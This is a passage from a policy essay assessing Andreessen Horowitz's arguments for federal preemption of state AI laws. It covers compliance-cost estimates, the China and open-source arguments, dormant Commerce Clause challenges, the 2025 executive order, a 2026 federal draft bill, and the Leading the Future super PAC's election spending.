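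Even if no two of Chilson's 57 definitions contradict each other, a company may have to check its product against each one that becomes law. Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk" would discourage AI development. He also quoted Democratic governors with similar worries. One was Kathy Hochul, who said a few months before signing the RAISE Act that she didn't think differing state rules were "a model for inspiring innovation".

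Lovely answers that companies typically follow the strictest rules that apply to them. If so, the startup's bill is probably closer to the invented $360,000 than to the $1 million. Thierer objects that the strictest state then governs the whole country. That is a serious complaint, since Texans don't elect New York's legislators, but it is about who should make the rules rather than about cost.

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) rejected the patchwork argument. They pointed out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. Cars and food are awkward examples because, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, Congress overrode state rules on vehicle emissions in 1967, except California's, and later did the same for nutrition labels, both times after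 manufacturers asked for national standards. In each case, though, a federal rule replaced the state ones. The point about Europe applies more to large companies than to startups, which can put off selling in Europe more easily than they can avoid California.

Fu and Phillips-Robins take a middle position. They argue that differences between state laws don't justify preemption unless the industry has a truly national market with large economies of scale. Developing AI models meets that test but most uses of AI do not, a distinction close to the one the firm draws. But the federal rules they suggest starting with, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, go further than the firm's proposals.

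### What state AI laws cost

There are no good measurements of what the disputed laws cost, partly because none of them has taken effect. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, called the economic impact of AI regulation "largely unexplored". He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow new California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule. Their estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. He took this as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but the chatbots could equally have overestimated them. In September 2025 the AEI (2025), a free-market think tank, published an estimate, made with four language models, that AB 1018 would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That is $200,000 to $600,000 a year, which would be ruinous for a small startup.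 But the estimate didn't use any company's accounts, and the bill's requirements for audits and impact assessments were later removed.

Crenshaw, of the Chamber of Commerce, gives a far lower figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California, which also covers the state's new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. That would be less than 1 percent of a $2 million budget. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, a California legislative committee thought AB 1018 might cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year but described the amount as unknown.

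Andreessen Horowitz's Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledged in April 2026 that courts, which have to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits, rarely see systematic data on either. They proposed that before passing a law, states publish estimates of compliance spending, disruption, price changes and effects on product quality, along with how common the harm is and how much the law is likely to reduce it. States would then check these estimates every six to twelve months. They also wanted the Commerce Department to collect companies' actual costs anonymously, because companies may fear reprisals from regulators.

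These proposals are sensible and would be just as useful to defenders of state laws. They also weaken the firm's earlier case. Seven months before, the same two men had objected to the Colorado, New York and California measures partly on the grounds that the costs to other states "substantially outweigh any in-state benefits", but by their later account the data to show this did not exist.

### The China argument

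Perault argued in February that state rules force American developers to spend resources on compliance, so their products improve more slowly and users turn to products from other countries, possibly including China. He cited DeepSeek's model as evidence that this was already "our current reality". McCune said on the September podcast that if the United States had regulated AI as it regulated nuclear power, "We lose to China."

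DeepSeek shows that users will adopt a good Chinese model, but not that state laws caused them to. When the model was released in January 2025, the only state law with significant duties for developers was Colorado's, which was not yet in force.

China's own rules are another difficulty for the argument. Lovely pointed out that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States, and that its AI companies switched off their chatbots' image recognition during the national university entrance exams in June 2025. Chinese developers had meanwhile cut the American lead, once reported to be years, to months. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) concedes that China's approach is not light but replies that its rules are the same nationwide. If Chinese developers thrive under strict, uniform rules, Congress could match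 that advantage with a demanding federal law as well as with a light one.

Chinese progress also depends on access to advanced chips, the number of skilled researchers and the decision to release models openly. State legislatures have almost no influence over the first two. Andreessen Horowitz treats computing power and talent as matters for federal investment.

The China argument also fits poorly with the startup argument. In late 2026 the most capable public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. If the firm is right about fixed costs, these three American companies can absorb state compliance costs most easily. State laws would therefore help China mainly by holding back startups that might otherwise have overtaken these three. Perault believes that startups have always led American technology, and he names Edison, Ford and Tesla.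 He may be right, but the damage would then be slow and very hard to detect.

### Open-source developers

The firm's strongest argument concerns developers who publish their models for anyone to download. They cannot turn away users in New York, which a company selling access to a model over the internet can at least try to do. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a licence forbidding use in New York would be trivial to ignore, and that a developer who gives a model away cannot raise its price to cover the cost of compliance.

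The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer in Washington State could have become liable because a stranger used its model in New York, and might even have had to withhold the model from everyone. Some developers would probably have kept their models private to avoid that risk, leaving people in every other state with fewer models to use.

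The worry about China is also most plausible for open models. McCune argued that the world will build on either American or Chinese technology, and that restricting open American models would lead people to build on Chinese ones. As of late 2026, the best openly released models are Chinese. State laws are unlikely to be the reason, since the ones the firm fought have yet to take effect. More likely, the leading American companies don't release their best models openly because they make their money by selling access to them.

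Perault and Ramaswamy also overstate how many developers these laws would reach. They wrote that every open-source developer would have to comply with the state proposals, but they noted in the same post that the RAISE Act applied only above a certain training cost. The duties that begin in January are mostly disclosures and incident reports, and a developer can publish one transparency report for users everywhere. The problem would return if a state again tried to hold developers responsible for what strangers do with a published model, or set a much lower threshold.

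### The firm's financial interest

Sanders and Schneier attributed the push for preemption to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". They accused AI companies and their investors of promoting the argument about a patchwork of state laws for years because it also helps them seek subsidies and bailouts. Andreessen Horowitz is clearly one of those investors. Lower compliance costs would make its holdings more valuable, while people harmed by a badly tested product would bear most of the loss.

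Perault's reply that the firm's funds run for ten years is a good answer to the charge that it wants a quick profit, because a boom of six months or two years would be of little use to it. But the firm would also benefit from lower costs over those ten years.

Critics also ask why a firm that claims to speak for small companies so often agrees with large ones, including Meta, which also wanted preemption in 2025. Perault said the firm judges each policy by its effect on startups and doesn't oppose preemption merely because large companies like it. Meta's support is compatible with that reasoning, because a patchwork of state laws can cost Meta money and still hurt its small competitors more.

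The firm's interest in preemption is a reason to ask it for evidence. The firm is unusually well placed to provide some, because it could ask the startups it has invested in what they spend on complying with state AI laws and publish the answers without naming them.

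## Courts, the White House and elections after the Senate vote

After the moratorium failed, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Constitution already forbids some state AI laws. Judges who agreed could strike those laws down without a new federal statute. Figures on what startups spend would help the firm in court as well as in Congress.

### The argument from the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long held that this also limits the states, even where Congress has passed nothing, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. As Perault and Ramaswamy explained in September 2025, a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, burden interstate commerce excessively, or regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. Few AI laws favour local companies, so Andreessen Horowitz relies on the other two prohibitions.

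Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits. The threshold is unclear. Ramaswamy and Perault suggest that a law costing $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and ask whether $3 or $4 would be too much.

The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The Court upheld the ban, stressing that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there, and that they could pass at least some of the cost on to customers. Harm to a producer's preferred "methods of operation" was not enough to invalidate the ban. The Court also refused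 to invalidate a law merely because it has large effects in other states, and the dissenters agreed with that part.

*Pike* balancing survived because six justices wanted to keep it. The other three would have abandoned it because they doubted that judges can weigh money against something like animal welfare. In his dissent, Chief Justice Roberts would have sent the case back for a lower court to apply the test. That is less encouraging for the firm than Perault and Ramaswamy's incorrect claim that four dissenters would have struck down the pork law under *Pike*.

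Perault and Ramaswamy argue that developers covered by New York's RAISE Act would have none of the pork farmers' choices:

- **Leaving the state.** A developer that never does business in New York may find that another company has built its model into a service offered there. Anyone who publishes an open model has no way to keep it out.
- **Splitting the product.** The act's safety protocols and disclosures concern how a developer builds and tests a model. It cannot test only the New York part, and a statement about risks in New York alone would probably violate the act.
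- **Passing on the cost.** Many people use AI models free of charge, so there is no price to raise. A startup that does charge may lose customers to a larger rival that can absorb the cost.

They also argue that nobody has shown that the procedures the act requires make models safer, and that a malicious developer could follow all of them and still release something harmful.

Perault and Ramaswamy aimed their argument at the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, and it is much weaker against the act that takes effect in January 2027. The heaviest duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies mostly sell access to their models, so they could charge more or stop serving New York. They could also publish one safety framework for the whole country, much as a farmer could raise every pig to California's standard. Perault and Ramaswamy concede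 that a judge might see giving a product away as just a favoured way of doing business. They answer that New York could then end free access for every American, but a duty to publish reports is very unlikely to do that.

The benefits are also harder to dismiss than the firm suggests. Even a small reduction in the risk of the disasters the act is meant to prevent could be worth more than the cost of the reports. A judge who isn't sure must uphold the law, because the burden has to be *clearly* excessive for the law to be struck down.

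An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues against the assumption that state AI laws are suspect simply because they differ. It traces the idea to an earlier phase of the internet, when people thought online services could not be divided by location and companies often lacked the technical means to follow each state's rules. Today, a company selling access to a chatbot can usually tell which state a customer is in. Even the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which wants federal action against burdensome state laws, sees a "clear trend of judicial reticence" since *Ross* and concludes that Congress and the executive branch must act instead.

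A 2025 federal appeals court ruling gives some support to the firm's position on out-of-state conduct. The court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states. A state law that stopped a developer elsewhere from publishing an open model would be similar, so the firm would have a reasonable case against it. The firm's case against most disclosure rules would be poor.

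Kevin Frazier, co-author of the guide to the House moratorium, argued instead in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* that state legislators exceed their authority as soon as they admit they are acting in place of Congress. But under *Pike*, courts compare a law's burdens with its benefits, and a sponsor's statements don't change either one. Frazier also warned of nationwide chaos if California could redesign the engines of all cars, although California has long set its own emissions rules with Congress's permission.

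### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the first prominent test. In early April 2026 it sued in federal court over Colorado's AI Act, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds. Ramaswamy and Perault cited the suit a week later as proof that such challenges were "no longer hypothetical". xAI would have had an especially hard time supplying the data on costs that they say judges lack, because no company had yet had to comply with the act.

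Colorado repealed the act about five weeks after xAI sued. Courts normally dismiss challenges to repealed laws, so the case will probably never settle whether the original act was constitutional. The court seems not to have ruled on the Commerce Clause claim before the repeal. In late October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* still described a "court fight over Colorado", and the suit's current status is unclear. The replacement act would be harder to challenge, since it dropped the duty of care that the firm objected to most.

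Even a court victory would have had limited value to the firm, because a court strikes down one law at a time and other states can pass versions that avoid the fault the judge found. Only Congress can set a single rule for the whole country.

### The defence bill and the executive order

On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to pass preemption, this time by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, noted four days later that nobody had published the text. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill could be filibustered, so Republicans needed votes from seven Democratic senators. Bullock thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it failed.

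Andreessen Horowitz's position on this attempt is unclear. Its lobbying report for July to September 2025 listed the defence bill among many subjects, but the report covers the months before the attempt and doesn't show what the firm asked for. The firm did support the summer's measure. Perault said in *Who Regulates AI?* that "we supported the moratorium", though he understood why the word alarmed state lawmakers.

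In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directing the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge laws that may violate the dormant Commerce Clause, according to Ramaswamy and Perault.

A president can direct federal agencies in this way, and the prospect of a federal lawsuit may make some legislators cautious. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Companies must keep obeying the law until a court blocks it. To win, the task force must show that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The government's lawyers face the same *Pike* test and shortage of data as xAI on Commerce Clause claims. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since the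 order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The firm has treated the order as useful. In their April 2026 post, Ramaswamy and Perault neither formally endorsed nor criticised it, but they expected officials to produce data that could reach judges. They wanted the White House office that reviews federal regulations to publish a cost-benefit analysis of any state law that the attorney general or commerce secretary flags. Federal lawyers would then file the analysis in court. Ramaswamy and Perault added that such evidence could also help a well-designed state law survive, and that states should file evidence of their laws' benefits.

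### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on June 4, 2026, that combined preemption with federal rules. This was a return to Obernolte's original view that preemption must come with a federal standard.

The draft, called the Great American AI Act, is 269 pages long. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also put existing federal AI programs into law.

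Tech Times' headline describes the draft as a freeze on consumer protections, while GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says it covers laws "related to AI development". Both could be right, because a law can protect consumers by regulating developers. Colorado's original act, for example, did this in part by imposing duties on developers, which a ban on state development rules could have blocked.

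The firm's position on the draft is also unclear. The draft's focus on development matches what the firm had asked for, and three years would fit Perault's "initial learning period". The firm's December 2025 roadmap did not include audits, and Perault has dismissed them as paperwork. But the draft's audits would apply to four of the largest developers and no startups, so the firm, which speaks for Little Tech, would have little reason to reject the draft over them.

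Tech Times reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats came out against it within hours. Roll Call quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan's name on the draft had not won her party's support. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, Andreessen and Horowitz began funding a super PAC network called Leading the Future, acting on their 2024 promise to back friendly politicians. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The network planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the AI industry, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future wants a single national AI standard that overrides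 state laws.

The network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign-money tracker. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The four supplied about 93 percent of the money raised. The tracker lists the gifts under each donor's name but also credits the founders' $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz.

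Some published totals are larger. In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Other totals include money from the network's opponents. For example, the $79 million that AI super PACs spent covers both Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit connected with Public First, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", KERA News (2026) reported. A widely quoted total of $250 million also includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spent most of it.

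Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of its total spending. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

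Bores's defeat may deter other state legislators from writing such bills, which was presumably part of the purpose. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future did not get a sceptic of AI regulation in Bores's place. The effect of the money is also hard to judge, because more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

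In the November general election, the network's committees spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, supporting her with $5.2 million. She lost by more than four points to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican on whom the network spent about $590,000, also lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom it supported with about $260,000, won a close race against a Republican backed by Public First. Most of the network's general-election money went to safe seats, according to Stan, so the number of its candidates who won would be weak evidence of its influence.

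The network claimed victories in the spring primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that this success let it expand support for candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". After the November elections, Public First, one of its critics, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Crypto money dominates that count, so it is a poor measure of Leading the Future's performance. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White added that neither industry had publicly acknowledged how badly its money had done in close races.

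Public First's verdict is too strong. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including Public First's candidate in Florida, in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters were also angrier about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures, than about which government should regulate AI models. The results do show that the network's money wasn't enough to elect its favoured candidates in a bad year for their party. The network still has just over $20 million, according to Stan.

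### Preemption in the next Congress

The new Congress is very unlikely to pass a moratorium without federal rules. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers and can keep a preemption bill from reaching a vote. They can't easily pass their own rules, because Republican senators can filibuster a bill and Trump can veto it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible.

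Any such standard would probably require Democrats to accept some preemption and Republicans to accept real duties for developers. Bullock proposed that Congress preempt state laws only on subjects it regulates itself. A federal law that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information, for example, would displace state laws on those two subjects but leave self-driving cars to the states. He cited airline deregulation as a precedent. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left them free to regulate things like airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

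Andreessen Horowitz could get much of what it wants from a bargain like that, because its main demand is one national set of rules for building models. But the short list of disclosures in its roadmap is unlikely to satisfy Democrats who rejected a draft with twice-yearly audits. The firm would probably have to accept duties such as incident reporting and safety testing, at least for the largest developers. It would also be bargaining after the New York and Colorado laws take effect on January 1 and companies begin to learn what those laws cost them.
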